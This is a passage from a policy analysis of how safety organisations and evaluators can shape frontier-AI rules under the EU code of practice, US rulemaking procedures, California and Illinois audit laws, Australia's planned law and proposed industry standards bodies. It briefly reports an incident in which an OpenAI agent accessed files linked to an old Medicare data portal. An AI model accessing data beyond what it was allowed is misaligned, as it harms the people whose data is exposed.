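The Ombudsman also asked how the Commission would decide whether to give the code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, which the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows it to do. Nemitz and Oueslati think this would make the code the official yardstick even for companies that had not signed it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the full code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

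During the first year, the AI Office promised to work with signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice. Enforcement became stricter on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act rather than the code, so a company that left the code would still be subject to these powers.

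Outside evaluators can take part in this work as contractors. The AI Office planned a €9.08 million tender for technical help in monitoring compliance and assessing risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Act also gives companies that build products on another developer's model the right to lodge a complaint against that developer. It does not give safety organisations this right, although they can still write to the AI Office.

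Article 56 also leaves updates to the AI Office, which must encourage and facilitate a review of the code where appropriate, especially as technical standards emerge. The Act does not require the Office to invite the 2024 participants back.

The signatories discuss how to apply the existing code in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about models in everyday use could support risk assessment. The taskforce cannot rewrite the code, but if signatories agree on what counts as adequate time or a similarly safe model, that could affect evaluators as much as an amendment would. Evaluators cannot join the taskforce by signing the code, because only developers sign it.

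### The advisory forum and the scientific panel

The AI Act also created two permanent bodies through which outside experts can advise the authorities. One of them, the advisory forum, has members from industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia, balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests. The Commission appoints its members for two years and can extend their terms to at most four years. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the three European standards organisations are permanent members.

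Under Article 67, the forum may prepare opinions, recommendations and written contributions when the AI Board or the Commission asks for them. A safety organisation with a seat could suggest wording for an opinion on outside evaluation, but the forum has no express power to submit that opinion on its own initiative. The forum publishes an annual report on its activities, where members may also be able to record their concerns.

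The scientific panel has a narrower scope but can act without a request. Its experts must be independent of developers and declare their interests publicly. They advise the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and help it develop evaluation methods. Under Article 90, the panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts.

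An alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not require it to. Each alert concerns a particular model rather than the text of a rule. The panel has more influence on wording through its advice on methods, because a recommendation on how long testing takes could support a later change to the code. A developer's employee could not sit on the panel, whereas the forum must include industry.

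### The sample clause in the code of practice

A safety organisation in the second working group would have had about two weeks in November 2024 to submit the sample clause as a comment on the first draft, which set no minimum period for testing. The chairs could have adopted the clause, changed it or ignored it without giving reasons. Developers, by contrast, could explain their objections to the chairs in a workshop of their own.

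The chairs eventually compromised by giving 20 business days only as an example. A fixed minimum would have been clearer for evaluators, but it might have given developers another reason not to sign.

An organisation that wanted the fixed minimum in 2026 would have to wait for the AI Office to open a review and then get a place in it. Under the Commission's reading of its own powers, the organisation could not simply ask the Commission to insert the clause. It could seek support from the scientific panel or hope that the Commission would ask the advisory forum for an opinion.

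Enforcement could have an effect sooner. If a signatory gave evaluators 10 days, the AI Office could ask why that was adequate when the code suggests 20. If the office decided that 10 days were too few, other developers would probably allow more time, although a developer with a simpler model or a narrower test could still argue for less.

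## Rights to propose rules in national law

US federal law gives outsiders a legal right to propose a rule and get an answer, a right that commenters on the EU code of practice never had. The right helps only if an agency has the power to make the rule, and for frontier AI no federal agency clearly does. California and Illinois passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and Australia announced plans for a national law.

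### Petitions to federal agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out how US agencies make regulations, which it calls rules. Under 5 U.S.C. 553(e), every agency must give an "interested person" the right to petition for a new rule or a change to an existing one. A company, an evaluator or a safety organisation can include complete draft wording in its petition.

1. The organisation files the petition. A good one contains the proposed text, the evidence for it and the statute that allows the agency to adopt it.
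2. The agency considers the petition. It must finish within a reasonable time, but the Act sets no deadline.
3. If the agency refuses, it must promptly tell the petitioner and briefly state its grounds.
4. If the agency agrees, it starts the ordinary procedure for making a rule and may change the wording.
5. The petitioner can ask a court to review a refusal or a very long delay, but must first show that the agency's inaction harms it or its members.

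The best-known example began in October 1999, when a group of non-profits petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The EPA refused in 2003. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that judges can review such refusals but should defer heavily to the agency. It also held that the EPA had to base its reasons for refusing on the Clean Air Act rather than on general policy. The EPA issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars in 2010, more than ten years after the petition.

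The petitioners had two advantages that an AI safety organisation would probably lack. The Clean Air Act already covered air pollutants very broadly, and Massachusetts had joined the lawsuit and could show that it was losing land to rising seas.

### Notice and comment

Agencies make most important rules by a procedure called notice and comment:

1. The agency publishes the proposed rule, or a description of the subjects it will cover, in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
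2. Anyone may send written data, views or arguments. Agencies often allow 30 to 60 days.
3. The agency considers the comments and publishes the final rule with an explanation. Courts expect it to answer significant comments.
4. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later.
5. People whom the rule harms can challenge it in court, for example because the agency exceeded its powers or ignored an important objection.

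A commenter can get a reasoned answer and, in some cases, have a judge check it. But courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that nobody is surprised by a duty they had no chance to comment on. An organisation that suggests something entirely new in its comments may be told that the idea needs a separate proposal, so it is especially valuable to influence a proposal before it is published.

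In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters counted the EPA's recorded contacts with outside groups on 90 toxic air emission rules. Before the EPA published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule, such as meetings, calls and letters, while public interest groups had fewer than one. Industry also sent about four-fifths of the comments on the published proposals.

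The number of contacts doesn't show how much each one achieved. The EPA had to base these standards partly on what the cleanest plants already did, so it needed data from the companies that ran them. A regulator of frontier AI would likewise need data from developers. A safety organisation that waited for the official proposal could find most of the technical choices already made.

Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with the changes that agencies made between the proposed and final texts. The changes tended to follow what business commenters wanted, but not what other commenters wanted, and business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. The rules were mostly low-profile. A rule on frontier AI would attract more attention from politicians and the press, which might help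 other commenters. Businesses may also have sent better evidence, in which case the agencies were partly responding to expertise.

*Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, a more recent study of financial regulation by Carpenter and colleagues, has broadly similar findings. It linked comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, to data on the wealth of the organisations that sent them. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more likely to get the changes they asked for. These rules followed a major financial crisis and received plenty of public attention, so attention alone may not be enough to make influence more equal.

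### Negotiated rulemaking

Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency can let the affected groups write the proposed rule with it. The procedure resembles the working group that drafted the UN disability convention:

1. The agency decides whether the subject is suitable. It considers whether a limited number of identifiable interests are affected and whether their representatives are likely to agree in time.
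2. It publishes the proposed membership of a committee. Groups that think nobody on the list represents them have at least 30 days to apply for a seat or nominate someone.
3. The committee, normally of no more than 25 people including at least one from the agency, negotiates the text with the help of a facilitator.
4. Consensus means that every interest on the committee agrees, unless the members choose another definition.
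5. If they agree, the agency uses their text as far as the law allows, and publishes it for notice and comment like any other proposal.

Committee members can therefore draft text and block a consensus. The agency can pay the expenses of a member who could not otherwise afford to take part and whose presence the committee needs. However, the agency chooses whether to set up a committee, and nobody can challenge that choice in court.

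Supporters expected negotiated rules to be quicker and to cause fewer lawsuits. Coglianese tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997), using the EPA's 12 completed negotiated rules. They took about 2.8 years on average, compared with roughly three years for the EPA's other rules. Opponents challenged six of the 12 in court, compared with about a third of the agency's other significant rules.

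The sample is too small to show that negotiation causes lawsuits, because two fewer challenges would have lowered the rate to a third. Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped to develop the procedure, objected that Coglianese included rules on which the committee had not fully agreed and gave too much weight to minor legal challenges. But even when interpreted in negotiation's favor, the 12 cases provide little support for the promise that it would reduce lawsuits.

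Participants still seem to value the procedure. Langbein and Kerwin (2000) interviewed people who had worked on eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rules. Those in the negotiations rated both the process and the resulting rule more highly, although taking part required more work. The extra work would matter to a small evaluator, which might have to send the same specialist to committee meetings for months.

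### The missing federal power

All these procedures need an agency with legal power over the subject. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Commerce Department controls some exports, but Congress has not told either to decide how developers must test their models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made developers report on their training plans and safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 and an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

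Applying old statutes in new ways has also become riskier. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A developer that objected to compulsory outside testing could now ask judges to decide for themselves whether Congress had authorised it.

The federal body that knows most about the subject is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly known as CAISI. According to the department, the centre evaluates AI systems, develops testing methods with other agencies and works on international standards. It is also supposed to protect US companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. It belongs to NIST, which writes guidance and technical standards but does not regulate, so a petition to the centre for a binding rule would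 fail regardless of the evidence.

The House Science Committee (2026) published a draft bill in June that calls for a study of whether the centre should have more authority and how much money it needs. Money is already a problem. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research on AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026.

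The centre had two directors in four months. The first, Collin Burns, lost the job within days in April 2026. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, with which the administration was in a legal dispute. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. The centre still had no permanent director in early November.

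Two unnamed former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and funding. If the former officials' account is accurate, the lack of a permanent director would make it harder for the centre to resist pressure to alter its findings.

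Moving AI policy towards the White House would also weaken outsiders' legal rights. The president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, so nobody can use section 553(e) to petition him for a rule, and he doesn't have to publish a draft for comment. In October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which reports to him and his chief of staff. It will coordinate the government's contacts with public interest groups and AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). These groups have no legal right to a meeting, though they may be given one.

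The administration has sometimes asked for comments anyway. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 incorporated feedback from more than 10,000 public comments, according to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026). However, the plan is a policy statement, and the White House had no duty to explain which suggestions it rejected.

### What private auditors may decide in California and Illinois

Illinois and California wrote private auditors into three laws in 2026. The laws differ in how far these auditors can choose the criteria they check companies against.

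| Law | What the private body does | Where the criteria come from |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits large developers every year from 2028 | The statute and the developer's own safety framework |
| California SB 813 | Assesses AI risks with metrics and methods that it proposes itself | The verifier, within conditions set by a state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Audits the controls that companies need to comply with state law | State law and recognised industry standards; the auditor's own procedure may fill gaps |

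The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors the smallest role in setting criteria. It requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside evaluators. An independent auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, including that it follow its own framework.

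The auditor must use "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and can recommend better ways to ensure compliance, but it cannot set a limit on risk or require a particular test. The developer has more influence over the criteria than the auditor because it writes the framework. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Act as the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit.

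California's SB 813 gives private bodies more freedom, but developers don't have to use them. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to prepare a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028. An applicant must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency writes the criteria for designation, which cover expertise, independence and conflicts of interest. It must also develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, for example when a verifier fails to follow appropriate standards.

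A verifier can therefore help decide what counts as an acceptable risk assessment, but only for its own work, so two designated verifiers could test the same model in different ways. SB 813 does not set a minimum safety level for models, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

Outsiders can also influence the state's criteria through working groups, which the agency must set up to help identify standards and develop procedures. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must report their findings to the legislature but does not have to adopt their proposals or answer each one. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

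AB 1405, which the governor signed at the same time, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit covered by the law must first register with the same agency. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Each auditor must also file its standard operating procedure, list the standards it uses and explain any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

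The words "to the extent" give auditors some room to set criteria. Few recognised standards exist for testing frontier models, so an auditor may have to rely on its own procedure until a standards body issues a standard. The agency can reduce this freedom by adopting regulations. The law also recognises the professional standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private body, for licensed accountants who carry out these audits. Those standards govern how an accountant collects evidence and reaches a conclusion, not how safe a model should be.

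### How SB 813 changed on its way through the legislature

The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification of AI, as the bill's source. In California, a bill's source is usually the organisation that proposed it to a legislator or sponsored it. Fathom had no legal right to have its proposal introduced, but any member of the legislature can introduce a bill, so it needed to persuade only one.

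The bill lost much of its original force. An early version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from models that failed to meet the bodies' own requirements. If someone sued a certified developer for injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

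Later versions moved more power to the state. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* analyses a version in which a new state commission would have developed audit standards. The enacted law drops the commission, certification and the presumption of reasonable care. It keeps Fathom's central idea, official recognition for private verifiers, but removes developers' main incentive to hire one.

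Other governments are considering licensing private verifiers. A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license them and require large developers to hire them for audits, according to DLA Piper. Virginia has ordered a study of whether such a system would work there. A federal licensing law could finally give outsiders an agency to petition, if it included the power to make rules.

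### Australia's planned law

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would introduce compulsory safety rules for frontier AI companies. It acted after an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent accessed files linked to an old data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The authorities did not learn of this until September.

*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and respond to updated standards. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. According to the ministers' joint statement, quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the regulator would work with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

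Private evaluators may get less work from this plan than its wording suggests. Officials said the institute itself, a government body, would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked the government to set clear requirements for testers' skills.

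The Office of AI in the prime minister's department is drafting the law, which the government expects to introduce in early 2027 (Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*). It held a public consultation until 9 October. The consultation dealt mainly with data centres and companies that train large models in Australia (International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*, 2026). The November plan covers every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. OpenAI, or a safety organisation following its work, might therefore have had little reason to comment on independent evaluation in October.

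The government has promised more consultation, and Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or an independent evaluation. Outsiders can therefore still propose definitions. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* (2026) mentions industry and trading partners as the groups to consult on the standards, but the October consultation was open to the public. Organisations can also approach Parliament, where a joint committee on AI recommended all six duties in October, before the government announced them.

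Australian law has no general equivalent of the US right to petition an agency for a rule and receive reasons for a refusal. Ministers and regulators should consult before they make detailed rules under a statute, but under the Legislation Act 2003 a failure to consult does not make the rules invalid. A safety organisation that wants stronger rights would need Parliament to put them in the new law.

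### The sample clause in national law

A safety organisation could petition the Federal Trade Commission to adopt the sample clause, arguing that releasing a powerful model without outside testing is an unfair business practice. The Commission would have to reply, but could refuse because Congress has not given it the power to set testing periods. CAISI could include the testing period of 20 working days in voluntary guidance, which developers could ignore.

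This would change if Congress passed a law on private verifiers and told an agency to write rules on access. Negotiated rulemaking might suit the clause, because only a few developers and evaluators would be directly affected and a committee of 25 could include most of them. The agency would find it harder to decide who should speak for the public. If the committee could not agree on 20 days, the agency could still propose that period itself.

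In California, the organisation could ask for a place in an SB 813 working group and propose that verifiers get at least 20 working days with a new model. This would not require any developer to hire a verifier. Under AB 1405, the organisation could ask the agency to regulate how auditors work, but requiring developers to give access would probably go beyond that law. Auditors must already report material gaps in the access they received, so the audit report might at least record that a client allowed them only five days.

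In Illinois, the organisation could also try to persuade a large developer to put the 20 days in its published framework. The developer would then have to keep to that period or risk a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, and the annual auditor would check whether it had complied. The developer could later shorten the period by changing the framework, but it would have to explain why publicly.

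Australia may be the best place to propose the clause as binding law, because its government has already accepted that companies must allow independent evaluation. The organisation could submit the 20-day period as part of the missing definition and ask for private evaluators to qualify alongside the AI Safety Institute. Developers will probably submit their own wording, and the Office of AI will decide which version goes into the bill.

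## Private standards bodies, with and without a government supervisor

In the United States, private organisations write binding rules for brokers and electricity companies, and a federal agency decides whether the rules take effect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a similar organisation for frontier AI, but under their latest reported plan no government agency would supervise it.

### How FINRA changes its rules

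The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. It is a non-profit that regulates US brokerage firms and is funded by their fees. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so most firms cannot leave over a rule they dislike without giving up that business.

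FINRA needs the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, for most rule changes. The usual steps, which rest largely on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, are:

1. FINRA's staff draft a rule, often with advice from committees that include member firms. FINRA may ask the public for comments at this point but does not have to.
2. FINRA's board approves the proposal.
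3. FINRA files the wording with the SEC, along with its reasons, the likely effect on competition and a summary of any comments.
4. The SEC publishes a notice, and anyone may comment, normally for 21 days.
5. Within 45 days of the notice, or 90 with an extension, the SEC approves the rule, rejects it or opens a fuller review.
6. A fuller review must end within 180 days of the notice, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved.

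The SEC must approve a proposed FINRA rule that is consistent with the Act, even if it would prefer different wording. Some changes, such as new fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself after public notice.

An investor group can comment on a rule FINRA proposes, and it can challenge the SEC's approval in court if the rule harms the group. It cannot make FINRA consider a rule the group has drafted, because the legal right to petition for a rule applies to agencies and FINRA is not one. The group could petition the SEC instead.

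FINRA's board has at most 25 governors. Member firms elect seven: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. The chief executive and a few other industry governors also sit on the board. Public governors, who may not have significant business ties to brokers, must outnumber the industry governors. Former officials and policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that this rule has not ended concerns about the board's independence. Public governors' interests can change over time, and the board's attention can then move away from the public.

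### How NERC writes electricity standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards that are meant to prevent large power cuts. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises it. Outsiders can enter NERC's process at an earlier point than FINRA's:

1. Any person or organisation may request a new standard or a change to an existing one.
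2. A standards committee, which the industry's interest groups elect, accepts the request, returns it for more work or rejects it. The committee must explain a rejection in writing.
3. A drafting team of technical experts writes the standard, publishes it for comment and responds to the comments.
4. The interest groups vote on the draft in separate segments.
5. NERC's board, whose trustees must be independent of the industry, adopts the standard.
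6. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject.

NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) allows everyone whom the standards materially affect to take part in the voting, and forbids NERC from imposing financial barriers or requiring voters to belong to another organisation. An earlier draft of the manual (2018) contains a balance rule that no two interest categories may dominate the process.

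Voters fall into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers and government bodies. NERC calculates the share of yes votes in each segment and combines the shares. A standard passes if the combined result reaches two-thirds and at least 75% of registered voters return a ballot, as NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) illustrates. A segment with fewer than ten voters has less weight, so one or two voters cannot control a full segment's weight.

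In July 2026 voters approved a standard on how solar plants, wind farms and batteries must stay connected during grid disturbances, with 88.12% approval, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). The council voted no. An earlier version had failed in industry ballots, and in 2024 NERC's board used a special power to call a technical conference and a new vote, which the standard passed.

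FERC's power to order standards limits how far the industry can avoid a subject. NERC filed five proposed standards in November 2025 because the commission had demanded them in 2023 (FERC, 2026). The two-year gap also illustrates NERC's main weakness, a process that can be lengthy and struggles to keep up with new risks (Mitchell, *NERC Standard Modernization Effort Moves to Implementation Phase*). In February 2026, NERC's board accepted a task force's proposals for structural changes, including a review of priorities twice a year (Mitchell, *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*).

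### An invented ballot on AI

Suppose an AI standards body copied NERC's method, with five segments of ten voters each. One segment is for deployers, companies that use AI models in their own products or work. The body holds a ballot on a standard that developers oppose, and then 30 more developers enrol and vote no.

| Segment | Yes votes | Voters at first | Share | Voters after enrolment | Share |
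|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0 | 10 | 0% | 40 | 0% |
| Auditors | 8 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 80% |
| Safety organisations | 9 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 90% |
| Deployers | 5 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| Academics | 8 | 10 | 80% | 10 | 80% |
| **Simple headcount** | 30 | 50 | 60% | 80 | 37.5% |
| **Average of the segments** | | | 60% | | 60% |

The standard fails both times, because the segment average of 60% is below two-thirds. The 30 new voters lower the share of all voters in favor to 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%, but they do not change the segment average. Supporters still need to win over only four deployers, which would raise the average to (0 + 80 + 90 + 90 + 80) ÷ 5 = 68% and pass the standard.

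Developers remain powerful even when they are all placed in a single segment. If they all vote no, the other four segments must average 83.3% approval for the standard to pass. Here they average only 75%, so it fails.

One interest can also vote in several segments. NERC allows a company with several lines of business to join each segment for which it qualifies, with a different representative in each. A large AI company could similarly be both a developer and a deployer. If ten consultancies that depend on developers for business enrolled as auditors and voted no, the share of auditors voting yes would fall to 8 ÷ 20 = 40%, and the overall result to 52%. The definition of each segment therefore matters as much as how votes are counted. FERC has to approve changes to NERC's rules on who may register to vote, as NERC acknowledged when it submitted such changes.

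### From Hassabis's essay to the planned authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US body modelled on FINRA. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would have the body set benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier. Developers would at first submit those models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

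Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the body's funding, which would pay for skilled staff and large amounts of computing power. The body would consult developers when writing its first tests. Later it would write secret tests of its own, so that developers could not train models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers in a serious situation.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Hassabis told Axios that his talks with the Trump administration had been very positive and that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

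Bloomberg then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House was considering such a body under SEC supervision and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. FERC's authority over NERC also comes from a statute, so Kahn is too narrow in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with such authority. Neither statute covers AI, so a body with compulsory powers over developers would probably need a new law.

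The White House plan stalled after a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. In the Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. Both accounts rely on the same anonymous reporting, so they do not confirm each other.

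### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Hassabis has continued to defend the proposal in public.

The other details come from people who spoke anonymously to a technology news outlet for The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They gave the body's provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and said that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. As 李 retells the report, the authority would have four functions:

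- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises
- certifying auditors and audit firms.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the federal testing centre. Some members doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted the authority to add more tests. Stan notes that the reports do not describe any enforcement powers. FINRA can fine or expel firms that are legally required to be members, whereas a company could probably leave a voluntary authority with few consequences.

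By early December 2026 no announcement of a launch, a charter or a list of members had followed.

### Seats for outsiders, and Meta's objection

Hassabis proposed a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers publish their models for others to use and modify. He did not say how many seats they should have, who should choose them or whether they should outnumber the companies. He did not include safety organisations or the general public in his description of the board.

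The anonymous reports contain names but no rules on seats. Possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who headed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, was among the possible scientific advisers. 李 cautions that the group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes could bring an evaluator's experience to the authority, but her appointment would not give other evaluators the right to submit a draft. METR could also become subject to standards that its chief executive had helped write.

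ETV Bharat reports that Meta rejects industry-wide coordination and argues that no public or private body should govern AI safety and that each company should be responsible for its own products.

Nvidia's Huang takes a similar view. He told a conference that safety is an engineering problem for companies to solve, according to ETV Bharat. A company knows its own product best, but an accident can also harm people who never chose that product, and a company that tests thoroughly may fall behind a rival that does not. Meta's position is easier to understand as a worry about competitors. According to 李, the authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round, but their models could qualify later, under thresholds their rivals had chosen.

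### Four looser arrangements

Developers already take part in several other private or voluntary schemes, none of which has a supervisor like the SEC or FERC.

| Scheme | Who is behind the text | What it contains | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | An association of frontier developers | Technical reports on safety methods | None, since the reports are advisory |
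| Appia Foundation | A consortium, mostly of companies | Criteria for assessing AI systems | A company cannot claim that it conforms |
| White House accord | The administration and the companies that signed | Promises on internal controls and audits | Unknown |
| Dumfries House Principles | A non-profit drafter and the companies that signed | Ten general principles | Probably only criticism |

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its 2025 report on outside assessments describes them as a complement to developers' internal safety work (Frontier Model Forum (2025)). The report says outside assessors can bring independence and specialist knowledge, and are especially valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. An evaluator could cite the report to argue for earlier access, but it does not oblige the Forum's members to grant this.

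The Appia Foundation, which began in June 2026, aims to turn general standards, such as those of ISO and IEC, into criteria that an assessor can check. A company that builds on another company's model could reuse evidence that the model's developer had already produced. The 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens and Mastercard, according to the Linux Foundation (2026), the non-profit that hosts the project. They also include firms that could earn money from assessments, such as the testing company Nemko, but no AI safety organisation.

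Appia's texts could reach a wider audience than the Forum's by becoming international standards. The Joint Development Foundation, Appia's parent within the Linux Foundation, has already used the faster ISO/IEC route for finished specifications, and its format for listing software components became an international standard in 2021. National standards bodies might therefore later consider wording that an Appia member helped to write.

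A large developer can follow a draft through all these stages. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work in Appia, the Frontier Model Forum, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, NIST's AI consortium and five other standards groups. Few safety organisations could spare the staff to take part in half of them.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on each company's own arrangements. On 3 December the administration and the companies set deadlines for some of the promises. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what happens to a company that misses them. Some of the White House's wording is softer. For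 example, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the end of January.

Meta signed the accord, which is compatible with its opposition to a joint standards body because each company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board.

The Dumfries House Principles are the only one of the four schemes whose drafting was led by a non-profit outside the industry, the Ditchley Foundation. The foundation normally organises conferences on relations between the United Kingdom and the United States, and it negotiated for about two months to reach a text that the companies would sign. Under one principle, developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The principle does not specify how to divide the responsibility, which a court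 or an insurer would ask about. A drafter without any power over the signatories can choose the first wording, but may have to keep the final wording general enough that nobody refuses to sign.

### Arguments for and against self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue that industry money would help a standards body hire people who can test frontier models, most of whom work for developers or could earn a developer's salary. Nguyen and colleagues accept that industry can provide money and staff. They want developers to pay for shared testing tools, but want the writing of standards funded only from outside the industry. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Separating the funding this way would reduce developers' financial influence over the wording of the standards, although Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would fund the writing.

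A private body could also act quickly. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first, whereas the SEC's review of a single FINRA rule can take 240 days. Some of the extra speed would come from skipping public notice, comments and government review, the steps that give outsiders a say. As a compromise, the body could be allowed to update individual tests quickly but required to follow the full procedure when changing developers' duties.

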